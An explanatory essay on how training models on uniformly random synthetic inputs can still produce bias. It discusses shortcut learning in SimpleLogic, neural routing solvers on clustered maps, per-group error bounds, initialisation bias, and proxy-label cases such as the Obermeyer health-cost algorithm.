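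Zhang and colleagues used two other random samplers. Rule-Priority draws the numbers of adjectives, facts and rules, each uniformly within its range, then fills in the facts and rules at random and works out the answer. Label-Priority first marks each adjective True or False at random, then draws facts and rules that agree with those marks. Either sampler can produce every puzzle in SimpleLogic.

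They generated 560,000 puzzles with each sampler, 80,000 for each number of reasoning steps, and used them to train and test BERT, an early language model. These are the percentages of correct answers for puzzles that take zero, two, four and six steps:

| Trained on | Tested on | 0 steps | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-Priority | Rule-Priority | 99.9 | 99.7 | 98.3 | 95.5 |
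| Rule-Priority | Label-Priority | 99.8 | 99.3 | 90.4 | 57.3 |
| Label-Priority | Label-Priority | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Label-Priority | Rule-Priority | 97.3 | 53.0 | 59.5 | 69.2 |

Training on both kinds of puzzle together raised accuracy above 95 percent on both. But when Label-Priority was changed slightly to give each conclusion more alternative proofs, accuracy fell to 55.2 percent at six steps, where random guessing would score 50 percent.

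This case meets all four conditions for uniform training to carry over to real applicants. The labels are correct, because a program derives them. BERT can represent the rule, since Zhang and colleagues set its weights by hand so that it solved every puzzle. The training samples can include any puzzle, and the rules of logic stay the same in the test. According to the theory of covariate shift, the model would have learned to reason if it had unlimited data and perfect training. With limited data, it can score almost perfectly on average and still be wrong about whole classes of puzzle that its sampler rarely produces, because those puzzles barely affect the average. BERT is small by current standards, so a newer model would probably get different figures.

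### Why the number of rules predicts the answer

Part of what BERT learned instead was a shortcut. Adding a rule to a puzzle can allow new conclusions but never cancels an old one, so the more rules a puzzle has, the more likely any given statement is to follow. The answer is True for 49.9 percent of Rule-Priority puzzles with 38 rules and 92.7 percent of those with 80. Someone who only counted the rules could therefore often guess the answer without reading them. Extra facts also make True more likely, for the same reason, while longer lists of conditions make False more likely because every condition must hold before a rule applies.

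Zhang and colleagues found these patterns under Rule-Priority, Label-Priority and even uniform sampling. Only data from a sampler designed to cancel them would lack them. Their strength varies between samplers, so a model that relies on them does badly when the sampler changes.

In the lender's case, uniform sampling made the postcode shortcut worthless because the label depended on income alone, and income and postcode were drawn independently. When the label depends on several features, each one can help predict it. For example, if the lender approves anyone who meets at least two of three yes-or-no conditions, a model that uses only the first condition is right 75 percent of the time, even though uniform sampling makes the three independent. This shortcut comes from the labelling rule, P(Y|X), so collecting the inputs more carefully will not remove it.

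To test whether BERT was counting rules, Zhang and colleagues removed puzzles until about half were True at every number of rules up to 80. On six-step puzzles, a model trained on the original set scored 95.5 percent on the original kind but 88.3 percent on the balanced kind. Training on the balanced puzzles raised accuracy on six-step Label-Priority puzzles from 57.3 to 68.1 percent. So the model had been using the number of rules as a shortcut, and removing that shortcut helped but left a large gap in accuracy on Label-Priority puzzles.

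Removing many shortcuts this way quickly becomes expensive. If a share p of the puzzles with some feature have the answer True, and p is above one half, then keeping the same number of puzzles with an even split requires generating

1 / (2(1 − p))

times as many. For puzzles with 15 facts, 90.8 percent are True and the factor is about 5.5. Fixing the average length of the rules as well raises the True share to 97.5 percent and the factor to 20. Fixing the number of rules too raises them to 99.1 percent and about 56. These are only three of the countless features that someone could calculate from a puzzle, and some of the others may be too complicated for anyone to think of.

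### Somebody has to choose what to even out

Researchers in program synthesis, where a model writes a program from examples of what it should do, had already tried a more general form of this correction. In *Synthetic Datasets for Neural Program Synthesis*, Shin, Kant and colleagues (2019) studied a model for Karel, a teaching language in which short programs steer a robot around a grid. The model saw five pairs of before-and-after grids and had to write a program that turned the first grid in each pair into the second. It was right 73.5 percent of the time on tests from the generator that had produced its training data.

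Shin and colleagues listed summary features they thought mattered, which they called salient variables. For the grids, these included the size, the share of cells with walls and the number of markers the robot could pick up. On new grids that were as uniform as possible in these features, the model's accuracy fell to 27.9 percent. The model also did surprisingly badly on very simple programs, solving 16 percent of those with a single instruction. The generator had kept only programs with at least two instructions, one of them a move, so it had left out all single-instruction programs.

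Their correction was to make the salient variables uniform in the training data. Sometimes a program can draw them uniformly from the start. Where it can't, it generates examples as before and keeps each one with probability

(p_min + ε) / (p + ε)

where p is the frequency of that example's value of the chosen variable, p_min is the frequency of the rarest value, and ε is a small number that trades evenness for speed. If one value makes up 80 percent of the examples and another 20 percent, then with ε at zero the program keeps a quarter of the common ones and all the rare ones.

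On twelve new test sets, each with a particular mix of walls and markers, accuracy rose by 42 to 69 percentage points. Suh and Timen later rebuilt these tests in *Creating Synthetic Datasets via Evolution for Neural Program Synthesis* (2020) and got a smaller gain of about 33 points, mainly because the original model did better in their version. On 36 exercises that teachers had written for students, the corrected model solved seven and the original four, but when both learned from varying numbers of example grids, the corrected model solved 11 and the original 12. Making the salient variables uniform therefore helped the model on unusual test sets but did not clearly help it on problems written by people.

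Shin and colleagues named the choice of variables as a core limitation of the method, because a person has to know which variables matter before making them uniform. Suh and Timen had to make this choice for DeepCoder, a language for manipulating lists of numbers. They chose the smallest and largest numbers and the shortest and longest lists as salient variables, but could make them only slightly more uniform, because many inputs are invalid for a given program. On short programs, the resulting model solved 97.6 percent of problems from its own generator and 21.8 percent of those from a generator weighted toward small numbers.

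Suh and Timen proposed automatically searching for distributions on which the model did badly and adding examples from them to its training data. This brought accuracy on the small-number problems to 89 percent, and the model solved at least 70 percent of each of their five test sets of short programs. Even so, they had to decide which family of distributions to search. A lender balancing its artificial applicants would face the same difficulty. It might even out income and postcode but overlook length of credit history.

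### Problems that are too slow to label

Every generator so far could compute the right answer to any input it drew. For some problems that takes far too long, and sampling is then also subject to a mathematical limit. Yehuda, Gabel and Schuster (2020), in *It's Not What Machines Can Learn, It's What We Cannot Teach*, proved a theorem about NP-hard problems, which are at least as hard as any problem in the class NP. A yes-or-no problem is in NP if every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, and in coNP if every "no" has one. The theorem assumes that NP and coNP differ, which most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved.

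Under that assumption, no efficient sampler for an NP-hard problem can produce every example with its correct label. A sampler is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the example's length. Labeling the examples that such a sampler does produce is not NP-hard, so a model trained on them learns an easier sub-problem.

The proof uses the sampler's random numbers as evidence for each label. Anyone who has them can rerun the sampler and quickly check that it produces the same example and label. Every example the sampler can produce therefore has a short proof of its answer, whether yes or no, which puts the sampled problem in both NP and coNP. If an NP-hard problem were in both classes, the classes would be equal, contrary to the assumption.

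Yehuda and colleagues illustrated the danger by training a network to decide whether the results of one database query always include those of another. They labelled a small set of examples with a slow exact solver, then made 99 variants of each with edits that preserve the label. The network scored 94.2 percent on new examples from the same process. Its accuracy dropped on a complete list of 537 million small examples and dropped further on a set of larger ones, which testing only on examples from the original process would not have revealed.

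The theorem does not apply to most of the other cases here. Fast exact methods exist for divisors, eigenvalues, Collatz steps and SimpleLogic, so an efficient sampler can produce and label any example. The distortions in these cases come from the proportions in which examples appear. Even for NP-hard problems, the theorem does not rule out drawing examples uniformly without labels, or labelling a small number of them slowly.

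### From distortion to social harm

Most of these distortions, such as those affecting pairs of numbers with a greatest common divisor of 7, could not disadvantage any group of people. A distortion becomes a social harm only if someone uses the model for decisions that affect people and the inputs it handles badly come from some groups more than others. If a bank used the eigenvalue model to estimate risk, the model would fail on the type of matrix those estimates need. That would be a serious software fault, but it would not be unequal treatment if the model failed in the same way for all customers.

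The shortcut in SimpleLogic could more easily arise in decisions about people. Rules for credit or welfare benefits often have the same form, with facts about the applicant and conditions that lead to a decision. Suppose an agency generates random files, labels them correctly under its own rules and trains a model on them. If extra facts can only help an applicant, long files will qualify more often than short ones, and the model may learn to favour long files. Young people and recent immigrants often have short files, even when the few facts in them are enough to qualify. The model could then reject eligible people from these groups, although every label was right and no official had made a prejudiced decision. This risk is plausible but unmeasured, since none of these experiments involved decisions about people.

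The choice of scale or list can matter more directly, because it determines how many examples of each sort of person the training data contains. Drawing incomes uniformly produces half as many applicants below 40,000 as uniformly drawing the loan in years of income, so a model with limited training may be less accurate for poorer applicants. The same applies to the protected attribute. If the lender's form divides group A into four subgroups and lists group B as a single entry, a uniform draw over the five entries makes group B 20 percent of the training data.

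## Can a model that is accurate over all possible inputs still fail one group of people?

Suppose the lender moves to a longer form with 20 yes-or-no questions, trains on uniform draws, and finds that the model is right for 99.9 percent of all possible applicants. That figure is an average, so it is a poor guide to the model's accuracy for any one group.

Let ε be the error rate under uniform inputs, p the fraction of the input space that a group occupies, and e the error rate within that part of the space. The overall error is a weighted average:

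ε = p × e + (1 − p) × (error rate on all other inputs)

The last term cannot be negative, so p × e is at most ε. Dividing by p gives

e ≤ ε / p

with a cap of 1, since nobody can be wrong more than 100 percent of the time.

Twenty yes-or-no questions allow 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 different forms. Suppose that seasonal workers all give the same answers to ten of them, such as no permanent contract, no employer pension and no fixed workplace. The other ten questions leave 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible forms for the group, or 1/1024 of the total. A model that is 99.9 percent accurate over all possible forms can be wrong on 1,048 of them. It could therefore be wrong on every form a seasonal worker could submit, and on 24 others. The lender would need an overall accuracy of more than 99.995 percent for that figure alone to guarantee an error rate of at most 5 percent for this group.

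This bound is the worst case if all 1,024 forms are equally common among seasonal workers. If the errors fell evenly, the error rate for seasonal workers would also be 0.1 percent. But if half of them fill in the form identically, an error on that set of answers would affect half the group, and their error rate could exceed the bound.

### Why real people fill a small corner

Like a group with ten fixed answers, real populations occupy very little of a large input space. A form with forty yes-or-no questions can be filled in about 1.1 trillion ways. If everyone on Earth filled it in differently, their answers would cover less than 1 percent of the possibilities.

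Some answers are also much more common than others. Suppose that on each of the lender's 20 questions, 90 percent of people give the usual answer, independently of their other answers. Then 87 percent of people have at most three unusual answers. Only 1,351 forms, or 0.13 percent of all possible forms, have so few, while a uniformly drawn applicant has ten on average. A model could be right on 99.9 percent of possible forms and wrong for 82 percent of people if its errors fell on the most common forms. Correlations between answers concentrate people on even fewer forms. For example, hardly anyone is both retired and in primary school.

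Uniform training data have the same problem. Among 100,000 uniform draws, about 98 would resemble seasonal workers, and most of the rest would not resemble any real person.

### When the model is too simple for the rule

If the model learns the true rule exactly, as it can under the four conditions described earlier, ε is zero for every group. When some error remains, the clearest example of what determines where it falls is a model that is too simple for the rule.

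Suppose an applicant's correct score is y = x², where x is a feature such as years in work, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The program draws x uniformly and labels every example correctly, but the model can only draw a straight line. The line with the smallest average squared error has a slope equal to the covariance of x and x² divided by the variance of x. Both are 1/12, so the slope is 1. The line also has to pass through the averages, which are 1/2 for x and 1/3 for x², so the best line is

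ŷ = x − 1/6

At x = 0 the correct score is 0 and the line gives −1/6. At x = 1 the correct score is 1 and the line gives 5/6, so people at either end score 1/6 too low. In the middle, at x = 1/2, the correct score is 1/4 and the line gives 1/3, which is 1/12 too high. The errors average to zero over the whole range, so the average error would not reveal them.

If one group's members are spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.6 and another's below 0.1, the model scores the first group 0.08 too high on average and the second 0.12 too low. More data would not help, because fitting the model to a billion uniform draws would give the same line.

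### What the learning method prefers

A flexible model can also concentrate its errors on one group. Neural networks tend to learn simple patterns before complicated exceptions, and an exception may apply to exactly one group. Suppose that a high income last month means that an applicant will repay, except among seasonal workers. Seasonal workers with a high income are about to finish their season, and those with a low income are about to start, so the rule is reversed for them. "Approve if last month's income was high" is then wrong for all 1,024 of their forms and right for every other form, which makes it 99.9 percent accurate. Training penalises those errors, so a network might eventually learn the exception, but a lender that stops training at 99.9 percent accuracy may stop before then.

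A network's architecture can give it a preference for one class before training begins. In *Initial Guessing Bias*, Francazi, Lucchi and Baity-Jesi (2024) ran pictures of cats and dogs through small image networks with random weights. Networks with ReLU and max pooling usually put nearly all of the pictures in the same class, while networks with another set of standard components usually split them about evenly. The favored class depended on the random weights, so the preference averages out over many networks but remains in individual ones.

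ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so its outputs have an average above zero. The next layer multiplies that average by its own random weights, which gives one class a head start on every input. Francazi and colleagues measure the strength of the effect as

γ = (variance of the head start across random weights) / (variance of the output across inputs)

When γ is large, the differences between inputs are too small to overcome one class's initial advantage, so the network predicts that class for almost every input. Max pooling, which keeps only the largest of several numbers, strengthens the effect, and so does adding layers to a network that already has it.

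The theory behind these results assumes purely random inputs with no difference between the classes, so the preference cannot come from a distortion in the data. The preference can also depend on the range of the inputs. Some networks have a preference when the inputs are between 0 and 1 but none when they are centred on zero, so drawing uniformly from 0 to 1 can create a bias that drawing from −1 to 1 would avoid.

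Training usually removes most of this preference, as it must for the model to work. If two classes are equally common, a network that puts 90 percent of inputs in one class can be at most 60 percent accurate. Francazi and colleagues found that networks lost the preference as their accuracy rose, but took longer to lose a stronger initial preference. They also found the preference in pre-trained networks with a new, untrained final part, which could matter when the later training is short.

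The loss function matters too. In *Effects of Initialization Biases on Deep Neural Network Training Dynamics*, Pellegrino, Szczecina and Fieguth (2025) trained the same network on ten classes of images with three different losses. With the usual loss, the average probabilities for the ten classes evened out within the first pass through the data and then rose together. Another loss ignores any example whose label has a predicted probability of 10 percent or less, assuming the label is probably wrong. With that loss, the favoured class regained its lead, and accuracy on the other nine was still poor after 20 passes.

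An initial guessing bias favours an answer, such as "reject", rather than a group of people. It could plausibly disadvantage one group if the training data contained too few examples from that group's part of the input space to correct the initial guess. Neither set of experiments tested this, because neither involved groups of people.

### Routing solvers on clustered maps

Researchers have measured how route-planning models trained on uniformly random inputs perform on other inputs. In the travelling salesman problem, a solver must find the shortest round trip through a set of points. Researchers usually train neural solvers on points scattered uniformly over a square, but real customers cluster in towns and along roads. Uniform sampling could produce any map, but the chance that 100 points all land in the left half of the square is about 1 in 10³⁰. Clustered maps are such a tiny share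 of all possible maps that a solver can have a low average error and still make large errors on them.

*Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers* (Askari, Teymourian and colleagues, 2026) tested three solvers, AM, POMO and LEHD, on maps of 100 points. Each solver built one route per map. The gap is how much longer that route was than the one from an exact classical solver.

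| Solver | Trained on | Gap on uniform maps | Gap on clustered maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| AM | Uniform maps | 4.35% | 41.40% |
| POMO | Uniform maps | 0.85% | 7.00% |
| POMO | Clustered maps | 3.18% | 2.61% |
| LEHD | Uniform maps | 0.57% | 1.49% |
| LEHD | Clustered maps | 0.85% | 0.45% |

Askari and colleagues also looked for the cause and found that AM and POMO sweep around the map in a fixed direction while moving back and forth between its edge and its centre. This works tolerably on evenly scattered points but causes needless jumps between clusters on clustered maps. LEHD plans several stops ahead and adapts to the layout. When they retrained POMO on clustered maps, it swept through each cluster before moving to the next.

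*MixRoute* (Yi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) makes the widest comparison, testing solvers on 179 variations in the layout of the points, customer demands, vehicle capacity and delivery times. POMO's gap on the travelling salesman problem rose from 0.88 percent on uniform maps to 3.89 percent on clustered ones. When delivery vans had limited capacity, its routes were 0.93 percent shorter than the classical solver's on uniform maps, but 7.11 percent longer when the customers formed a ring and 8.30 percent longer when they lay in stripes. On CVRPLIB, a standard collection of test problems that includes practical ones, the average gap was 11.80 percent. Some of that increase is due to size, because these problems have up to 1,000 stops and the solver had trained on 100.

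Other tests found similar results. *Adversarial Instance Generation and Robust Training for Neural Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) examined solvers that balance two or three objectives, and found that the gap widened as the test maps moved further from uniform. Ba, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Survey on Neural Routing Solvers*, found that many neural solvers did worse on unfamiliar problems than simple rules such as always driving to the nearest unvisited stop. Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *RRNCO*, collected distances and travel times from 100 cities, where a one-way street can make the trip from A to B longer than the trip back. No scattering of points can reproduce this difference when distances are measured in straight lines, because those are the same in both directions.

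A delivery firm that relied on one of these solvers could give slower or more expensive service to villages strung along a valley than to an evenly spread suburb, even though the solver's training data contain no opinions about customers and route length is an objective measure. None of these papers measured such effects on people.

### Is bias a data problem?

In *Moving beyond “algorithmic bias is a data problem”*, Hooker (2021) argued that models reflect more than their data, because design choices can amplify or reduce the harm. Her examples include the length of training and differential privacy, a technique that limits how much a model can reveal about any one person's record. Both can change a model's accuracy on groups that are rare in the data. Her position differs from what *The Ethics of AI in Education* (2024) describes as the general view, that biased data is the main cause of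 biased models.

Hooker also argued that correcting the data is costly and requires knowing in advance which sensitive features cause the trouble, as well as having complete labels for those features and all their proxies. Random generation makes the labels easier to get, since the lender's program generates every value itself, but it doesn't show which answers are proxies for sensitive features among real people.

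The MixRoute experiments support Hooker, because they changed the model but still trained it on uniform maps. Yi and colleagues altered only POMO's normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside a network. The gap fell from 3.89 to 2.12 percent on clustered maps and from 11.80 to 7.94 percent on CVRPLIB. With customers in a ring, POMO's routes were 7.11 percent longer than the classical solver's, while the altered model's were slightly shorter. The comparison used the released version of POMO, so differences in training may explain part of the gain. The change also made some results worse, with the gap rising from about 8 to about 13 percent when the width of the delivery time slots varied.

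Evidence from face analysis is weaker. *Exploring Disparity-Accuracy Trade-offs in Face Recognition Systems* (2025) found that architecture affected both accuracy and differences between groups more than the loss function did. But some of the models had been pre-trained, so they differed in earlier training data as well as architecture.

The best measurement on the other side comes from Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*. They used automatic classifiers to label the apparent gender of almost 200 million people in LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned images from the web. For each of more than 2,000 words for kinds of people, such as "sailor", they calculated how often the accompanying pictures showed women and compared this with how strongly image models associated the word with women. A straight-line fit from the data predicted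 60 to 70 percent of the variation in the models' gender bias between words, both in CLIP, which matches images with text, and in Stable Diffusion.

This is good evidence that data matter a great deal for stereotypes, which helps the case for random data. But the 60 to 70 percent figure describes variation between words in models that had all trained on similar data, so it doesn't show that data cause that share of all bias. The remainder could come from subtler patterns in the data or from amplification by the model. The results for race were inconclusive.

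The data may also be easier to change than the algorithm. *On the relationship between research parasites and fairness in machine learning* argues instead that perfectly balanced data about people are often impossible to get, so algorithms have to help. A generator largely removes that obstacle, because the lender can produce as many artificial seasonal workers as it likes.

The straight-line example suggests that the error has more than one cause. It occurs because the model can only fit a straight line, and the distribution of x determines which people it affects. A different distribution would move the error to other people, while a curved model would remove it under any distribution.

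### What the remedies achieve

*Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence* lists three causes of algorithmic unfairness: models that suit the majority best, too little data from minorities, and noise in the recorded outcomes. Each needs a different remedy, and better sampling of inputs cannot remove noise from the outcomes.

More capacity helps when the model is too simple. If the lender adds an x² term to its straight line, the error vanishes for everyone. Among the routing solvers, LEHD puts most of its layers into choosing the next stop, and its performance dropped far less on clustered maps than that of AM or POMO. But LEHD also learned by copying good solutions, while the others learned by trial and error, so its architecture may not be the only reason. More capacity doesn't help the seasonal workers if the network could already represent their exception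 but never learned it.

Targeted sampling is the natural remedy for this group. The lender can hold the group's ten shared answers fixed, draw the other ten uniformly, and make these applicants half of the data. The group's share p is then at least one half, so if the overall error on the new mixture is 0.1 percent, the group's error is at most 0.2 percent, down from the old bound of 100 percent.

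*On Distributional Dependent Performance of Classical and Neural Routing Solvers* (2025) reports that training neural routing solvers on samples of the kind of map they will face made them competitive with classical solvers and sometimes better, although classical solvers kept their lead on the travelling salesman problem. Yi and colleagues also tested a version of POMO trained on three kinds of map. Its gap was 1.12 percent on clustered maps, down from 3.89, and 1.02 percent on uniform maps, up slightly from 0.88.

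But if the model is too simple, targeted sampling only moves the error. A lender that drew x from the lower half of the range would get the line x/2 − 1/24. People at the bottom would then score 1/24 too low instead of 1/6, but people at the top would score 0.54 too low. The table shows a milder version of this tradeoff for POMO. Training it on clustered maps cut its gap on clustered maps by more than half but nearly quadrupled its gap on uniform maps. LEHD lost much less performance on uniform maps when trained the same way.

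Instead of choosing the mixture by hand, the lender can train for the worst-off group. Ordinary training minimises the average loss. Group distributionally robust optimisation, which *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) describes, looks for the model parameters θ that give

minimum over θ of [maximum over groups g of L_g(θ)]

where L_g is the average loss on group g. This also protects against every possible mixture of the groups, because the average loss on a mixture can never exceed the loss on its worst group. When data are scarce, a practical version gives more weight to the examples with high losses as training goes on.

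If each value of x counts as its own group, this method changes the lender's line from x − 1/6 to x − 1/8. The largest error falls from 1/6 to 1/8, but scores for people in the middle are now 1/8 too high instead of 1/12, and the average squared error rises by 31 percent. Whether this trade-off is fair depends on what the scores are used for.

Someone also has to list the groups. A lender that grouped applicants by sex and age could reduce the highest error among those groups and still reject every reliable seasonal worker, because these workers would make up a tiny fraction of each group.

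## Can bias enter through the labels or the definition of the task?

So far the lender's labels have been correct, and any unfair treatment has come from the model's mistakes. Now suppose a manager distrusts certain neighbourhoods and writes a different labelling rule that approves applicants only if they have a high income and a favoured postcode. A model could learn this rule perfectly and still be unfair.

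The old data had the distribution P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y|X). If the lender draws its inputs uniformly instead, and U(X) stands for that uniform distribution, the new data have the distribution

U(X) × P(Y|X)

Only the first factor has changed. The manager's postcode condition belongs to the second, so it applies to the artificial applicants just as it would to real ones. Among the 200 applicants described earlier, the rule approves 45 percent of group A and 15 percent of group B, a demographic parity gap of 30 points. Of the 50 people in each group who would repay, the rule approves 45 in group A and 15 in group B, so the equalised odds gap is 60 points, as large as if the lender had approved by postcode alone.

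Uniform sampling helps the model learn the manager's rule. That rule differs from the fair rule, "approve if income is high", only for high earners from other postcodes. If the manager relabelled the 1,000 old records, 50 would belong to such people, so a model that ignored postcode would match 95 percent of the labels. In 1,000 uniform draws, about 250 would belong to such people, so the same model would match only about 75 percent. Training on uniform draws therefore gives the model a much stronger incentive to use postcode.

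Loan officers also make exceptions, which would blur the pattern in real records, but a formula has no exceptions. Uniform draws vary each feature independently, as a well-designed experiment does, and so isolate the discriminatory effect. The rule does not use group membership, so deleting that column would change nothing. Some audits would also miss the problem, for reasons explained in a later section.

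Bias can enter when a manager writes prejudice into a formula, but that case is unusually simple. More often, it enters through decisions that look technical, starting with which questions to put on the form.

### Which features exist

A program that generates random inputs can vary only the features that somebody has listed. If the lender's form has no field for existing debts, an applicant with no debts and an otherwise identical applicant with large debts are the same input and must get the same label.

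Adding a feature can also make a model worse at predicting the outcome that matters, if the model is trained on a proxy for that outcome. In *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023) simulated a population in which arrests depended both on people's behaviour and on how heavily police patrolled their neighbourhood. One model predicted future arrests from past arrests alone. A second model also used neighbourhood and always predicted arrests better, but it was worse at predicting who would offend when neighbourhood had little effect on behaviour.

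Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily patrolled area. That person has probably committed fewer offences, because an offence there is more likely to lead to arrest. They are also more likely to be arrested again, because the police are still there. Neighbourhood therefore raises their predicted risk of arrest even though their risk of offending is lower.

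Write Y for the true outcome, Y′ for the recorded stand-in, Z for the extra feature and X for the others. For models that are linear in Z, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues proved that leaving Z out predicts Y at least as well whenever

Cov(Y, Z | X) and Cov(Y′, Z | X) have opposite signs

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive if two quantities tend to rise together and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. Anyone with the records can calculate the covariance with Y′. The one with Y usually rests on an assumption, because nobody has a complete record of who offended.

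Even if a generator drew neighbourhoods uniformly and independently of everything else, a formula fitted to arrests would still assign higher risk labels to people from heavily patrolled areas.

### When cost stands in for medical need

The standard example of a badly chosen outcome comes from American health care, where hospitals and insurers use commercial software to find patients with complex needs for programmes that give them extra attention. By industry estimates, such tools assess about 200 million people in the United States each year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used. The researchers had its inputs, its scores and data on what later happened to the patients, which is rare for commercial software.

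Their data covered primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015, including 6,079 who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White and no other race. The hospital automatically put patients forward for the programme if their score was above the 97th percentile. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who considered whether the programme would help.

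Obermeyer and colleagues asked whether the same score meant the same state of health. With R for the score and H for health, an unbiased score would satisfy

E[H | R, Black] = E[H | R, White]

where E is the average. It did not. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8, a difference of 26.3 percent. A White patient therefore reached the cut-off while considerably healthier. If the score had treated equally sick patients equally, the Black share of those receiving extra help would have risen from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

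The cause was the label, because the software predicted the cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for how much care they needed. Across the whole sample, Black patients had 58 percent more active chronic illnesses than White patients, but their care cost only 12 percent more. They made fewer outpatient visits and more emergency visits. According to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, spending could be the same despite different levels of need because more of the spending on Black patients went on urgent treatment, such as emergency visits for complications of diabetes.

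A count of recorded illnesses is also an imperfect measure of health, because people who see doctors less often may have undiagnosed illnesses, but that would probably make the true difference larger. Laboratory results pointed the same way, with higher average blood sugar and blood pressure among Black patients. Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* reports that the manufacturer confirmed the bias beyond one hospital, in national data on more than 3.5 million patients. The manufacturer then worked with the researchers on a label that combined cost with the number of active chronic conditions, which cut the bias by 86 percent on one measure.

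Suppose a hospital had used random data to try to avoid this problem. It could draw the diagnoses, prescriptions, past visits and other parts of each medical history uniformly at random. It could then label each artificial patient with an expected cost, using a formula fitted to real bills. The artificial patients would have no race, and every history would be equally common. But the formula would still assign a low cost to someone who was ill and had rarely seen a doctor, because such people had cost little in the past. A model trained on these labels would therefore give low scores to real patients who had trouble getting care. In this example, only changing the label, as the manufacturer did, addresses the cause.

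### Correct labels for the wrong question

This kind of problem has several overlapping names. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses "label choice bias" for the Obermeyer case, where the harm came from a poor choice of what to predict. *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (Tal, 2023) calls the resulting mismatch between cost and need "proxy bias" and distinguishes it from two other faults.

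| Name | What is wrong with the label | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Label bias | It misreports the fact it should record | A test misses a disease |
| Proxy bias | It measures a different kind of thing from the goal | Cost in place of medical need |
| Target specification bias | It measures the right kind of thing under the wrong conditions | Deaths under unequal care in place of the risk under equal care |

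Target specification bias is the hardest to notice, because every label can be accurate. In Tal's main example, from 1995, Rich Caruana was helping to develop models to advise doctors on which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital. The label was whether the patient had died, and there was no reason to think the deaths had been miscounted. But one learning method produced the rule that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death. Doctors knew that asthma made pneumonia more dangerous, so they often sent these patients straight to intensive care, where aggressive treatment saved many of them. A hospital that followed the model would have given asthmatics low priority and taken away the care that had kept them alive.

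The model had learned

P(death | features, the care such patients usually get)

while the doctors needed

P(death | features, the same care for everyone)

Drawing artificial patients uniformly, with asthma in half of them, would not show how likely patients would be to survive if they all got the same care. More careful record-keeping would not show this either, because no hospital has records of every patient getting the same care. Someone has to estimate that likelihood, using assumptions about how treatment affects survival.

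The lender could have the same problem. Suppose it used to charge higher interest in unfavoured postcodes, and more people there fell behind because their payments were larger. Its records of who repaid would be accurate, but a rule based on them would rate people from these postcodes as worse risks, even if they would have repaid as reliably as other borrowers at the ordinary rate.

Guerdan and colleagues list five reasons why a recorded outcome can differ from the one people care about. The record may measure the wrong thing. A past decision may have changed the outcome, as intensive care did for the asthmatics. The outcome may be missing for people who got a different decision, such as applicants whom a lender refused. Past decisions may have left some groups out of the records more than others. Finally, an unrecorded factor may have influenced both the decision and the outcome. A generator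 that labels every input has no missing outcomes, but if its formula came from real records, all five problems could already have affected that formula.

Chouldechova and colleagues proposed the Oracle Test, a thought experiment in which we imagine a model that predicts the recorded outcome perfectly and consider what concerns remain. The test suits uniform sampling well because, even with unlimited data and a suitable model, training on uniform samples can at best produce a perfect copy of the labelling rule. For example, a perfect predictor of medical costs would still have sent too few Black patients to the programme.

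### A statistical test for unwanted targets

The true goal is often impossible to observe, so a developer may not be able to check directly whether a model predicts it. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) describes a statistical test that compares how well the model predicts acceptable stand-ins for the goal with how well it predicts something it should not, such as race. The model passes if it predicts the acceptable outcomes better.

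The test takes the model's score for each person and converts it into a probability for each outcome separately, using data set aside for this purpose. It then calculates a loss for each outcome. With one acceptable outcome, the quantity of interest for person i is

Δᵢ = (loss on the unacceptable target) − (loss on the acceptable outcome)

and the model passes if these differences are convincingly above zero. With several acceptable outcomes, the test ranks the losses for each person and checks whether the unacceptable target tends to rank worst. A failure is inconclusive, because the sample may simply have been too small.

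Coston tried this on models that predict whether law students will have above-median first-year grades from their admission test scores and college grades. The acceptable outcomes were first-year grades, overall grades and passing the bar exam. An ordinary model passed for gender but failed for race, which it predicted better than any of the acceptable outcomes for 91 percent of people. A second model, trained to hide race, also failed.

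That 91 percent is weaker evidence than it looks, because 93 percent of people in this dataset were white. After the conversion, a score with no information would give everyone a 93 percent chance of being white and a 50 percent chance of above-median first-year grades. For a white student, the loss would be 0.07 on race and 0.69 on grades, so race would look much better predicted. A lopsided outcome keeps this advantage even though the score is converted separately for each outcome to make the losses comparable.

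Another of Coston's figures is more convincing, because it does not depend on how common each outcome is. A randomly chosen white student had a higher score than a randomly chosen non-white student 89 percent of the time. A randomly chosen student with above-median first-year grades had a higher score than one with below-median grades only 63 percent of the time. The model therefore separated students by race much better than by the outcome it was supposed to predict.

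The test also could not rule out that COMPAS, a score American courts use to assess the risk of reoffending, mainly predicts who is under 25 or who is Black. The result for race narrowly missed the significance level required to rule this out. Coston warns that passing would not have settled much, because the outcome treated as acceptable to predict was re-arrest, which is a poor measure of crime. The test also requires data on real people with recorded outcomes, so a lender with only artificial applicants cannot run it.

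### Who writes the rule

A lender with no suitable records needs someone to write the labelling rule by hand or build a simulator, which avoids copying old decisions directly. At St George's Medical School in London, an admissions program that had learned from earlier decisions screened out women and ethnic minorities. A hand-written rule need not repeat that discrimination, but it can still reflect the biases of the person who wrote it.

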